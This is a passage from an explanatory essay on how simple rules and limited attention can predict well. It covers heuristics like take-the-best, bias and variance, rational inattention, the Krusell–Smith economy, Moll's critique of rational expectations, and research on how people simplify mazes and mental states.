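Regression fit the original cases best but lost nine points on new ones, while each of the simpler rules lost four. Take-the-best therefore scored three points higher than regression on the new cases, using less than a third of the cues.

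The three-point lead is an average, and for the German cities the fair verdict is a tie. In *Reproducing Results*, Czerlinski, now writing as Whitmore (2021), reran the comparison on those cities alone, with 200 random splits into halves. On new cities, take-the-best scored 71.0 per cent, regression 70.8 and equal weights 70.2. Whitmore also explains that this version of regression was needlessly handicapped by estimating a constant that cancels out whenever one compares two cities.

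According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Nick Chater and colleagues later compared take-the-best with stronger methods than regression: a small neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and methods that look for similar past cases. Take-the-best matched or beat them when trained on up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind on larger samples. However, Chater's group had tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for training. When Henry Brighton tested them only on cities not used for training, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. The training sets had at most 83 cities, so the result is no guide to models that learn from millions of cases.

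### Why a wrong model can predict better

A rule that ignores relevant facts can predict better than one that uses them because a forecaster can affect two sources of error. Bias is error from a model's wrong assumptions, and variance is error from its sensitivity to the particular sample it learned from.

A baker with two shops wants to forecast how many cakes each will sell per day. The true averages are 52 at the north shop and 48 at the south shop, and daily sales at each have a standard deviation of ten. The baker knows none of these figures, but she has four days of records from each shop. She can forecast each shop's sales from its own four-day average, or she can average all eight records and use that number for both.

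Separate averages are right in the long run, but each rests on only four days and could easily be several cakes out. The variance of an average is the variance of a single day's sales divided by the number of days, so here it is 100/4 = 25. Pooling halves the variance to 100/8 = 12.5. On the other hand, the pooled forecast centres on 50, which is two cakes too low for one shop and two too high for the other, and this adds a squared bias of 4. For squared errors the parts simply add up:

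expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Irreducible error is the prediction error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available information. Here it is the day-to-day variation of 100, which is the same for both methods, so the table leaves it out.

| Records per shop | Method | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Separate | 0 | 25 | 25 |
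| 4 days | Pooled | 4 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 40 days | Separate | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 days | Pooled | 4 | 1.25 | 5.25 |

With four days of records, the baker does better to treat the shops as identical, even though they aren't, but from the thirteenth day on she does better to keep them separate. If the true averages were 60 and 40, pooling would have a squared bias of 100 and would do worse than keeping the shops separate, even with four days of records.

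Multiple regression resembles the separate averages. It estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for overlaps between cues, and those weights can change a lot from one small sample to another. Take-the-best needs only an order, which a person can work out by looking at each cue on its own. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a test that supports this explanation. When they replaced the simple order with one that recalculates each cue's validity to allow for the cues before it, the accuracy of take-the-best on new cities dropped to about that of the more complex methods. Percentages of correct choices don't split into bias and variance as neatly as squared errors do, but extra estimation made predictions worse in both cases.

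Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) use "bias bias" to mean a preoccupation with removing bias at the expense of variance. One of their examples is the hiatus rule, by which a firm treats a customer as lost after, say, nine months without a purchase. Customers surely differ in how often they buy, so the rule is probably quite biased. But the firm has only one number to estimate, so it has little opportunity to fit its rule to chance patterns in last year's sales.

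### When one cue is enough

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment where a person uses it. The idea develops Simon's comparison with scissors and lets researchers state when a given heuristic should work.

Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so a person who checks the cues in order and stops at the first one that separates two options will choose the same option as someone who adds up all the weights. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues can together outweigh the first, so the two methods will sometimes give different answers.

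A single cue can also be enough when one option dominates the other, that is, when it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The weights then make no difference. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, requires only that one option never falls behind in a running count that starts from the most important cue. For example, Hamburg goes ahead of Cologne on the fifth cue, and Cologne draws level on the sixth but never leads. Hamburg therefore scores higher whenever the more valid cues get more weight. Özgür Şimşek looked for all three conditions in 51 real data sets and found that each was common.

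These conditions guarantee only that one cue gives the same prediction as a weighted total of all the cues, and that prediction may be wrong. Stuttgart also never falls behind Essen in the running count, but Essen was the larger city.

Tallying suits somewhat different circumstances. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who found that equal weights do well when the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues correlate with one another. Many social questions meet these conditions. Someone with thousands of cases and a few independent cues of very unequal importance would do better to estimate the weights.

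### Flu and reoffending

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers screened about 50 million search terms and kept 45 whose popularity had followed past flu figures. With so many candidates, some terms will fit by accident or because they share a season with flu. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, which also peak in winter. Neural network researchers call a related failure shortcut learning. The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu, which began in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. After Google revised the system, it overestimated flu for long periods.

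Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that a recency rule was more accurate than the system. The rule forecasts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the most recent week's share. Last week's figure reflects the causes of the current outbreak, including unidentified ones, so the rule adapts within a week when conditions change. But it is always late at turning points, and it works only where someone already counts doctor visits. Search data could still be useful in a country without such a count, or as a supplement to last week's figure.

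The other case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has 137 items. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. On records from Broward County in Florida, both were right about two times in three. More than half of the defendants had no new arrest within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right more than half the time.

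The contrast between two items and 137 is less dramatic than it looks. The company behind COMPAS replied that most of the questionnaire serves other purposes and that the risk score draws on only six inputs. Dressel and Farid's result still shows that a court could get the same accuracy from two facts that are in every case file. It doesn't show that the other facts about a defendant are irrelevant, since they may largely repeat what age and criminal record already reveal. (A four-variable benchmark did similarly well against far more elaborate models in the Fragile Families Challenge, a test of predictions about children's lives.)

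### Giving a cue less weight instead of none

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that comparing heuristics only with ordinary regression leaves out the models in between. They built families of models in which a single setting controls how far the model's starting assumptions override the data. The model is ordinary regression when the data alone determine the weights, and it makes the same choices as tallying or take-the-best when the assumptions are strong enough. In their simulations, an intermediate setting did at least as well as either extreme.

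The baker can make the same compromise. She starts from the pooled average and moves some fraction *w* of the way towards each shop's own average. With four days of records, her expected squared error, again leaving out the day-to-day variation, is

12.5 + 12.5*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)²

The error is 16.5 at *w* = 0, where she pools, and 25 at *w* = 1, where she uses separate averages. At *w* = 0.25 the error is 15.5, lower than both.

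So the heuristics' better results show that ordinary regression relies too heavily on small samples, not that discarding information is the best policy. A statistician can correct this by giving the data less influence, but the gain depends on choosing *w* well. At *w* = 0.5 the baker's error is 16.6, slightly worse than if she had ignored the difference between the shops. The best value depends on how different the shops really are, which she would have to estimate from the same few records. Even a good *w* gave only a small advantage over pooling. Someone who has to judge without a calculator may reasonably settle for the heuristic, though a computer can try many values of *w* very quickly.

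### More parameters than months

Research on stock returns complicates the link between simplicity and a small number of parameters. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou forecast the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 economic series. They used random mathematical transformations to turn these series into as many as 12,000 predictors, and trained the model on as little as 12 months of data at a time. They found that investment results improved as the model grew, contrary to what the baker's logic would suggest.

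A large model can be steadier than a medium-sized one because it spreads the weight across more predictors. Suppose a model has to match a return of 2 per cent in a month from a single predictor with the value 0.1. The predictor needs a weight of 20, and if its value rises to 1 next month, the model forecasts a return of 20 per cent. Now suppose there are 100 predictors, all with the value 0.1, and the researcher picks the smallest weights that still match the return. Each predictor gets a weight of 0.2. If one of them rises to 1, the forecast moves only from 2 to 2.18 per cent. The preference for small weights restrains the model in much the same way as the baker's small *w*, even though the model has many more parameters.

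In 2025 Stefan Nagel accepted that the strategy had made money in the historical data but disputed the explanation. He showed that when a model of this kind has far more predictors than months, its forecast becomes a weighted average of the returns in the training period. The months whose economic conditions most resemble today's get the most weight, and in a 12-month window those are mostly the latest ones. Using the model therefore amounts to betting that recent returns will continue, and betting less when the economic series are volatile. When Nagel applied the same method to artificial data in which rises tended to follow falls, its forecasts still followed recent returns and the strategy lost money.

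If Nagel is right, the 12,000 predictors amounted to something close to the recency rule for flu, which happened to suit the market's history, and they revealed no hidden pattern in the economy. His argument is strongest for very short training periods, and it leaves open whether large models would find real patterns in longer records. The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's simplicity, since a model with thousands of them can make nearly the same forecasts as a one-sentence rule.

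## Choosing which variables to track in an economy

In the contest over German cities, researchers chose the nine cues in advance. A buyer has no such list, and almost any event could affect what she should do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that she can ignore most events because prices sum up what she needs to know.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and critic of central planning, used tin to show how people can respond to scarcity without knowing its cause. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who make cans use less of it because of the higher price, whichever event caused it. Others switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so the users of those substitutes also cut back. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though perhaps only a handful know why it is scarce.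 Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials.

The price of tin compresses the state of the whole tin market for someone deciding how much to use this month. Hayek thought that even a planner who knew everything would need a similar number for each scarce resource, so that she could adjust quantities a little at a time rather than rework the whole economy after every small change. Real planners know much less, since a lot of useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. Official statistics lose this knowledge by lumping together goods that differ in place and quality. This knowledge still affects prices, because the people who have it buy and sell.

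Hayek offered no measurements, and he conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and that rigid prices convey information less well. Today's price is also a poor guide to some decisions. A can-maker considering spending $2 million on equipment for aluminium cans needs to know whether tin will still be expensive in five years. A strike that will end next month and a mine that has run out could raise today's price by the same amount, so the cause matters for this decision. Unless traders quote a price for tin five years ahead, he has to track other variables.

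### What is worth noticing

In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), the economist Xavier Gabaix lists some things that could in principle affect a person's decision: her income, national economic growth, interest rates in Hungary, progress in plastics, and the state of the Amazon forest. Nobody follows all of them, and economists have tried to work out which ones a person would follow if attention took effort and she used it well.

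In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention, a model in which a person can take in only a limited flow of information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a quantity is normally distributed with variance σ², someone who receives *C* bits about it can at best reduce the variance of her error in estimating it to σ²/4^*C*. The first bit therefore removes three quarters of the variance, and the second removes three quarters of what is left.

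Suppose a shopkeeper is unsure about next month's sales, repairs and freight charges. If she learns nothing about them, her wrong guesses will cost her $16, $4 and $1 on average, and each loss is proportional to the variance of her error. She can learn two bits of information in total. Each fraction of a bit saves most where the remaining loss is largest, so she uses the first bit on sales, which cuts that loss from $16 to $4. She divides the second bit equally between sales and repairs, which cuts each loss to $2. She would track freight only if she had more than three bits.

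Gabaix objected that Sims's approach leads to very difficult calculations even for an ordinary problem such as dividing a budget among goods. The approach also treats every bit of information as equally hard to process, whatever its source, though most people find a price tag easier to read than the small print of a contract.

In Gabaix's model, a person starts with a default for each variable, typically its expected value (Gabaix, 2014, *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"*). She then moves a fraction *m* of the way from the default to the true value, where *m* is her attention to that variable. If bread usually costs $2 but now costs $3, and her attention to the price is 0.6, she shops as if it cost $2.60.

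The best level of attention depends on Λ, which measures how much the variable matters to the decision, and on κ, the cost of attention. In the simplest case, Λ is the variance of the variable multiplied by the square of how strongly the ideal action responds to it. Ignoring a share 1 − *m* of the variable's movements costs her ½Λ(1 − *m*)² on average, while attention costs her κ*m*. A little more attention saves Λ(1 − *m*) per unit and costs κ per unit. She should increase it until the two are equal, or pay none at all if even the first moment costs more than it saves:

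*m* = max(0, 1 − κ/Λ)

Here is the result for three variables when κ = 0.1. Full attention to any one of them would cost 0.1.

| Importance Λ | Attention *m* | Loss if she ignores it | Loss plus attention cost at the best *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The third variable drops out because she would save at most 0.025 by following it.

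This result depends on the assumed cost of attention. If the cost rose with the square of attention, a small amount of attention would cost almost nothing, and she would give the third variable a weight of 0.2 instead of dropping it. If looking at a variable had a fixed cost, she would look at it either fully or not at all. Gabaix points out that *n* prices then give 2^*n* possible sets to look at, or more than a billion for 30 prices. He chose a cost that gives some variables zero weight and keeps the calculations easy.

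A variable can have a small Λ because it hardly affects the decision or because it hardly moves, like the price of oil in a quiet decade. A person who still judges the oil price's importance by that decade will make poor decisions when the price starts to move.

To calculate Λ, she must already know how much each variable matters, which looks like the regress that made optimal search unworkable. The problem is smaller here because Λ depends on how much a variable usually moves, not on its value today. She can therefore learn it once and use it for years, though not for a variable she has never thought of.

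Gabaix's model makes some predictions that differ from the textbook's. If all prices and wages rise by 10 per cent, a fully attentive worker changes nothing, because her pay buys the same amount as before. A worker who notices the rise in her wage but not in prices thinks work has become more rewarding, and works more. In *Sparse Dynamic Programming and Aggregate Fluctuations* (2014), Gabaix describes a consumer who follows her income closely but hardly notices the interest rate, which would help explain why interest rates have so little connection with consumption growth. He also finds that such inattention makes economic shocks last longer and fluctuations larger. Other textbook results still hold. For example, people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. Inattention also does them very little harm as long as prices stay near their usual levels.

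### One number for a whole distribution of wealth

Gabaix's consumer takes the importance of each variable as given. In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, Krusell and Smith (1998) studied a model economy in which a variable's importance depends on what everyone else does. Households cannot insure against bad luck with their earnings, so they save, and some end up much richer than others. Firms use the savings as capital. Wages and interest rates depend on the total amount of capital and on economy-wide productivity, which rises and falls.

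To decide how much to save, a household needs to forecast future wages and interest rates. These depend on future capital, which depends on how much all the other households save, and that depends on how rich each of them is. The state of the economy therefore includes the whole distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith tried to replace it with the mean, using a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

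1. Assume that households forecast next period's capital *K*′ from current capital *K* and productivity alone, with the rule ln *K*′ = *a* + *b* × productivity + *c* × ln *K*.
2. Work out the best saving plan for households that believe this rule.
3. Simulate a large number of such households over many periods.
4. Fit the rule to the simulated data. If the new *a*, *b* and *c* differ from the ones the households believed, return to step 2 with the new values.

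The procedure ends when households believe the rule that their own behaviour produces. That rule could still forecast poorly, since the distribution could push capital away from the forecast, but it turned out to be almost perfect. *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents* (2010), a set of slides by the economist Wouter Den Haan, reports one such fit, with *c* at about 0.96 and an R² of 0.999997. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a rule accounts for, so this rule leaves about three millionths of the variation unexplained.

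Tracking the mean works because most of the capital belongs to people who save at similar rates. If every household kept a fixed sum plus the same fraction of its wealth, moving money between households would not change the total. Poor households behave differently because they have little to fall back on, but they own too little to affect the total much. Suppose the richer half of households own $980,000 out of every $1 million of capital and the poorer half own $20,000. Of each extra dollar, a richer household still has 97 cents next quarter and a poorer one has 80 cents. Moving $10,000 from the poorer half to the richer half would take half of what the poorer households own, but would raise next quarter's capital by only $1,700, or less than 0.2 per cent. Unlike the town totals in the Simon–Ando theorem, this total can be tracked without waiting for the shares inside it to settle.

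In later simulations of the same kind of economy, some households used additional statistics about the distribution. They forecast more accurately but did not become systematically wealthier.

The mean becomes a worse guide when people who respond differently hold a large share of the wealth. If the poorer half in the example owned $500,000 and lost half of it to the richer half, next quarter's capital would rise by more than 4 per cent. The mean can also be misleading when people are close to a limit. If 1,000 families each have enough savings to cover three months' spending, most can get through a month without pay. If 500 have six months' worth and 500 have nothing, the average is the same, but half of the families must cut their spending as soon as their pay stops. A forecaster who knows only the average cannot tell these situations apart, and the difference between them is greatest in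 a crisis.

### How a bad rule can fit well

Economists who copied the method often reported a high R² as proof that their rule was accurate. Den Haan (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, showed that a high R² is very weak evidence of accuracy. He took data from a Krusell–Smith economy and deliberately made the forecasting rule less accurate by lowering *c* and adjusting *a* so that the errors still averaged zero. He then recalculated R² and worked out how much the capital stock would fluctuate if the altered rule were true.

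| *c* | R² | Implied standard deviation of log capital |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.96 (original) | 0.999997 | 0.0248 |
| 0.954 | 0.9999 | 0.0217 |
| 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.0174 |
| 0.864 | 0.99 | 0.0113 |

A household that relied on the last rule would expect fluctuations less than half as large as the real ones, even though the rule has an R² of 0.99.

One reason is that capital moves slowly. Suppose it typically differs from its average by 2.5 per cent and changes by 0.25 per cent a quarter. Someone who always forecasts last quarter's value is typically off by 0.25 per cent, so her R² is 1 − (0.25/2.5)², or 0.99, even if she understands nothing about the economy.

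Den Haan's main objection is that the usual test supplies the true current value before every forecast, so errors never build up. For example, capital might be 10 per cent above its normal level, with 0.964 of the gap remaining each quarter, while a forecaster believes the figure is 0.954. If she sees the true value every quarter and forecasts only the next one, she is never more than 0.1 percentage points out. But households need long forecasts to plan their savings, and if she forecasts five years ahead, she expects a gap of 3.9 per cent when the true gap will be 4.8 per cent.

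Den Haan proposed a harder test, in which the analyst simulates the full economy, separately runs the simple rule from the same starting point with the same productivity shocks and without correcting it along the way, and then finds the largest gap between the two paths. In two artificial economies that he designed to be difficult for simple rules, R² was above 0.9998, but the largest error was at least 1.8 per cent even in the most favourable run. By comparison, capital in those economies typically strays only 2.5 per cent from its average.

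The original Krusell–Smith economy passes this test, with a largest error of 0.114 per cent. Besides R², Krusell and Smith had checked forecasts 100 periods ahead, which Den Haan considers just as demanding as his own test. Their result is secure for the economy they described, which has one kind of capital and one source of economy-wide shocks. It shows that the distribution of wealth can be almost irrelevant to a forecast, but whether this is true of a real economy depends on how people save.

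### Forecasting a mortgage rate

Benjamin Moll's *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024, revised September 2025) criticizes the assumption behind these models. Under rational expectations, the people in a model forecast with the same probabilities that the model itself generates. Moll asks the reader to imagine living in such a model and deciding whether to take out a mortgage. To forecast interest rates, the borrower would have to forecast how much of each asset everyone in the country owns, and perhaps everyone in the world. Moll thinks it self-evident that nobody does this.

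A rational borrower could not forecast future prices from current interest rates and wages alone, because two economies with the same prices today can have different distributions of wealth, and so different prices tomorrow. Current prices therefore group together situations that have different futures, which a causal state never does. A computer model of such an economy might divide households into 100,000 types, so the table of how households move between types would have ten billion entries. A computer can still update the distribution from one period to the next quite easily. The problem is so hard because each household needs a plan for every distribution that might arise. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation".

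If the best available computers struggle with this equation, Moll argues, economists should not assume that households solve it. They could reply, as defenders of optimal search do, that households only behave as if they had solved it. That defence is reasonable when the assumption is convenient and predicts well. But according to Moll, economists adopted rational expectations in the 1960s and 1970s largely because it made their models easy to compute and test, and it makes models with many different households hard to compute and test. It also doesn't fit people's forecasts in surveys, which differ widely, though under rational expectations everyone would share the same beliefs. Individuals overreact to news about their own circumstances, while average forecasts react too little to news about the whole economy. Moll cites one finding that people who have been refused credit become more pessimistic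 about inflation, unemployment and share prices.

Part of this disagreement may be noise. Respondents who are unsure tend to give probabilities nearer to 50 per cent, which makes them look pessimistic about unlikely disasters and optimistic about unlikely successes. Moll concludes that economists should interpret surveys with care rather than ignore them.

He criticizes Krusell and Smith nearly as strongly, because he knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts the mean of the wealth distribution in order to forecast interest rates. He prefers a variant of their method in which households forecast prices directly from past prices and perhaps a few other variables, such as the share of households with a mortgage. This change would make little difference in the original Krusell–Smith economy. With the production function they used, capital per worker is proportional to the wage divided by the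 return on capital before depreciation, so a household that knew both prices could work out the mean. The choice matters more in economies where prices carry less information.

### What could replace rational expectations

Moll does not offer a finished alternative. He sets three criteria that any replacement should meet.

The first criterion is that a theory must make the household's problem easier to compute. This excludes several well-known theories in their standard form, including rational inattention and Gabaix's later model of cognitive discounting. Suppose the rational forecast is that interest rates will be one percentage point above normal. A person in the cognitive discounting model might expect them to be 0.8 points above. She underreacts plausibly, but to get 0.8 she first has to know the rational forecast. The problem doesn't arise with the price of bread, because she can read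 it off the shelf. Moll accepts that such theories could meet the criterion if they distorted a simple forecast instead of the rational one.

A replacement must also fit the evidence on how people form expectations, including the survey findings. Finally, beliefs must respond to what happens in the model. They should be close to the truth in familiar conditions, and they should change when policy changes, or the model will be subject to the Lucas critique, the objection that past regularities may not survive a new policy.

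The easiest approach is to take people's forecasts from surveys and calculate the prices at which markets clear, given those forecasts. Economists call this a temporary equilibrium. It takes little computation because it leaves out the effect of prices on beliefs, but for the same reason it can't predict the effects of a new policy. Researchers can ask people what they would expect if the policy changed, but they then need a new survey question for every policy.

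Models of learning let beliefs respond without further surveys. In a simple crop market, for example, growers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect. For each dollar they expect above the normal price, they plant enough extra to push the actual price 50 cents below normal. In the first year they expect $10 above normal, so the price turns out to be $5 below. After that, they forecast each year's price as the average of all past prices. Their next four forecasts are $5, $1.25, $0.63 and $0.39 below normal. The forecasts approach the rational forecast, which is the normal price, even though the growers don't understand how the market works.

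Households in a Krusell–Smith economy could learn in the same way, but if their rule leaves out the distribution, they would not in general arrive at the rational forecast. They might instead settle on the best rule that leaves it out. Learning can also be slow, and in a changing economy beliefs may never settle. Moll regards this as a possible advantage, because beliefs that keep shifting can produce booms and busts. He cites 2025 work by Jacobson that studies the American housing boom of the 2000s using a model in which households learn about house prices.

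Moll and his co-authors are also trying reinforcement learning, a method from computer science in which an agent learns from experience how valuable each situation and action is, without having to forecast prices explicitly. Moll calls his case for all these approaches necessarily speculative, and he suspects that standard reinforcement learning would produce beliefs too close to rational ones to match the surveys.

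### The errors of a small model

Moll cites earlier work, including Pooya Molavi's 2022 paper *Simple Models and Biased Forecasts*. In Molavi's theory, people can use models with at most *d* state variables, which means they can carry at most *d* numbers forward from one period to the next. The true process needs more than *d*. People choose the best model within the limit, so their remaining errors come from the limit rather than from carelessness.

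The case of *d* = 1 shows why such errors are systematic. Suppose a café owner wants to forecast wages and vegetable prices, which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. On average, nine tenths of any gap between wages and their normal level remains the next month, compared with half for vegetable prices. With *d* = 1, she can carry forward only one number. If she tracks wages, her error variance is 0.19 for wages and 1 for vegetable prices, a total of 1.19. If she tracks vegetable prices, the total is 1.75, and tracking any mixture of the two gives a total in between. She does best to track wages alone and always expect vegetable prices to return to normal the next month.

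When vegetables are 20 per cent more expensive than normal, they will still be about 10 per cent more expensive than normal next month, which will surprise her. Her error will be in the same direction every time this happens, so somebody who tracked both variables could predict it, even though she has made the best use of the one number she tracks.

Molavi shows that this kind of limit makes decisions that depend on the future more persistent and makes different decisions move together more. The café example suggests that this happens because the most persistent variable is the most useful one to keep, and because a person whose forecasts all depend on the same number tends to change her decisions at the same time. In Molavi's applications, consumers respond more slowly to changes in productivity, and a central bank's promises about future interest rates have less effect, than in the standard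 model.

The accuracy lost by using a small model depends on how much the next variable would have improved it. In the Krusell–Smith economy, tracking a second statistic of the wealth distribution would have barely improved accuracy, but tracking a second number would have cut the café owner's total error variance from 1.19 to 0.94.

Another approach limits how far ahead people look. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) applies it to the Krusell–Smith economy and to a model of firms that compete by building capacity. People with no foresight make plans as if economy-wide conditions will stay as they are. People with one period of foresight work out the effects of each shock that could hit the economy next period, but treat conditions after that as fixed.

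In both models, forecast errors one, two and three periods ahead were larger when people had more foresight. People who anticipate more of the economy's possible changes build them into their decisions, which affects both the forecasts and the outcomes. However, everyone within each economy had the same foresight. A single household that looked further ahead than its neighbours would hardly affect prices, and might still forecast better.

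## How people simplify tasks, other people and groups

Economists decide in advance what the households in their models can track and how far ahead they can look. Psychologists have tried to find out what real people ignore, and some of the clearest evidence comes from maze experiments.

### Which obstacles people notice

A cyclist has to cross a town with four sets of roadworks. Her usual route over the bridge takes 20 minutes, but one set of roadworks has closed the bridge. If she ignores all the roadworks, she will ride to the bridge and have to turn back, and the trip will take 29 minutes. If she remembers only the bridge closure, she will choose another route and the trip will take 23 minutes. The other three sets are on streets she would not use anyway, so remembering them saves no time.

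Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a "construal". They define its value as

value of a representation = utility of the resulting plan − number of effects represented

An effect here is something like being stopped by a closed bridge. If the cyclist loses one point for each minute, her options compare as follows.

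| Roadworks she keeps in mind | Minutes she expects | Minutes she takes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 29 | −29 |
| The bridge | 23 | 23 | −24 |
| All four | 23 | 23 | −27 |

The formula uses the minutes she actually takes. If it used the minutes she expects, ignoring everything would look best. The bridge is also worth remembering, even though her best route goes nowhere near it. This let the researchers distinguish their theory from the simpler idea that people notice whatever is near their path.

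In the experiments, people moved a dot through on-screen mazes with walls in the middle and several obstacles, all in plain view. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles and, after each maze, rated their awareness of every obstacle. The researchers had calculated beforehand which obstacles were worth including, subtracting one point for each step and one for each obstacle included. People reported more awareness of those obstacles. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard-deviation increase in the theory's prediction.

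People may misreport what they were aware of, so the researchers also tested memory. They designed new mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best path but helped to determine which path was best. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. They were right more often about obstacles that were worth including according to the theory.

The researchers tested whether people remembered those obstacles because they were easier to see, or from moving around the maze. They had 88 other people look at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. Another 80 followed "breadcrumbs" along the planners' routes, so they made the same moves without having to plan. The theory still helped explain what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered. In another version,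 obstacles stayed hidden until a person moved the mouse over them, and people uncovered the relevant ones more often and looked at them for longer.

Ho and colleagues' results support the claim that attention varies in the direction the theory predicts. They compared the theory with ten rival explanations, such as distance from the path, and it was the most or second most important factor on all nine of their measures. Their stronger conclusion, that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally, doesn't follow from this, because people could follow the theory's ranking and still give too much or too little attention overall.

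The theory also doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. Seven obstacles can form 128 different subsets, and the researchers worked out the best plan for each one. Doing this mentally would take much more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. Gabaix chose a different penalty for attention partly to avoid this problem. An easier method would be to plan as if the maze were empty, check the route against the screen, and add any obstacle that blocks it. The cyclist could do the same with a map of the roadworks, and would need only two plans. This works when she can see the obstacles before setting out, but in dealings with other people she often discovers them only after she has started.

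### Beliefs, desires and real patterns

People are much harder to represent than mazes. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the usual shortcut the intentional stance. People who adopt it treat someone as rational, work out what that person probably believes and wants in their situation, and predict that they will act to get what they want. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics but had no notion of beliefs would need an immense calculation about particles to make the same prediction.

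This leaves the question of whether beliefs are real or just a convenient fiction. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed a test based on compression, under which a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrated this with pictures of black squares that contained varying amounts of random noise.

Suppose a picture made of 900 black or white dots shows five black squares in a row. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots have the wrong colour, a description can give the rule for the squares and then list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. The description is still shorter than the full list, but by less than a fifth. If each dot has an even chance of being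 wrong, the rule saves nothing.

Beliefs and desires pass the same test if they let people predict behaviour from far fewer facts than they would otherwise need, even with some errors. Dennett accepted that two people might describe someone differently and predict his behaviour equally well. One colleague might think that Tom is shy and another that parties bore him. Both expect him to leave the office party early, and each will sometimes be wrong about him at other times. Dennett saw no need for a further fact to settle which of them is right. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor disagreed. They held that beliefs are particular states inside the head, which would mean that at most one of the colleagues has described Tom correctly. The dispute doesn't matter for predicting when Tom will leave, but it could matter to someone who wants to change his behaviour.

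### A map of moods

Predicting people by their states of mind is still a large task, because there are so many states. Just 60 states, such as awe, drunkenness and satisfaction, allow 3,540 changes from one state to another, and nobody is likely to learn a separate probability for each.

People may simplify others' mental states by representing them along a few dimensions. Tamir, Thornton and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence that three dimensions organize mental state representation*, scanned the brains of people thinking about others' mental states. Three dimensions accounted for almost half of the variation in how the brain represented those states: whether a state is positive or negative, whether it involves thinking or feeling, and how intense or social it is. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* reports a different number of dimensions, so the number is not settled.

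In *Seeing the Social Future*, Mark Thornton, one of the researchers, compares the dimensions to a map on which people move more often between nearby places than distant ones. Awe and joy are close together, so one often follows the other, while rage is far from both. Three coordinates for each of 60 states come to only 180 numbers, and the distances between states roughly predict the likelihood of all 3,540 possible changes from one state to another.

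Thornton and Tamir (2017), in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, tested such forecasts against people's real emotions. According to Thornton's summary, *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics*, much of the data came from earlier studies in which volunteers reported their feelings several times a day. Other people then judged how likely someone feeling one named emotion was to feel another next. Their judgments correlated with the actual transition rates in all five data sets. Each of the three dimensions contributed to this accuracy, but together they did not explain all of it.

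*People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions* (Thornton and Tamir, 2021) gives a better idea of how accurate such judgments are. Thornton and Tamir asked people how likely one action is to follow another, such as running after stretching, and compared the answers with sequences of actions from film scripts, time-use diaries, written instructions and videos. The predictions were accurate in the sense of being clearly better than chance, but the typical correlation between one person's answers and the real rates was only 0.13 to 0.20. Averaging everyone's answers, which cancels some of the individual errors, raised the correlation to between 0.34 and 0.38, which is 40 to 55 per cent of the highest correlation possible with data this noisy.

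People were also much better at knowing which actions go together than at knowing their order. Their averaged answers had a correlation of about 0.4 with how often two actions occur close together, regardless of which comes first. The correlation for the difference between the two orders was at most 0.2. A map can't show order either, because the distance from cooking to eating equals the distance from eating to cooking. Thornton gives an example from emotions, where people are much more likely to feel tired after feeling energetic than to feel energetic after feeling tired.

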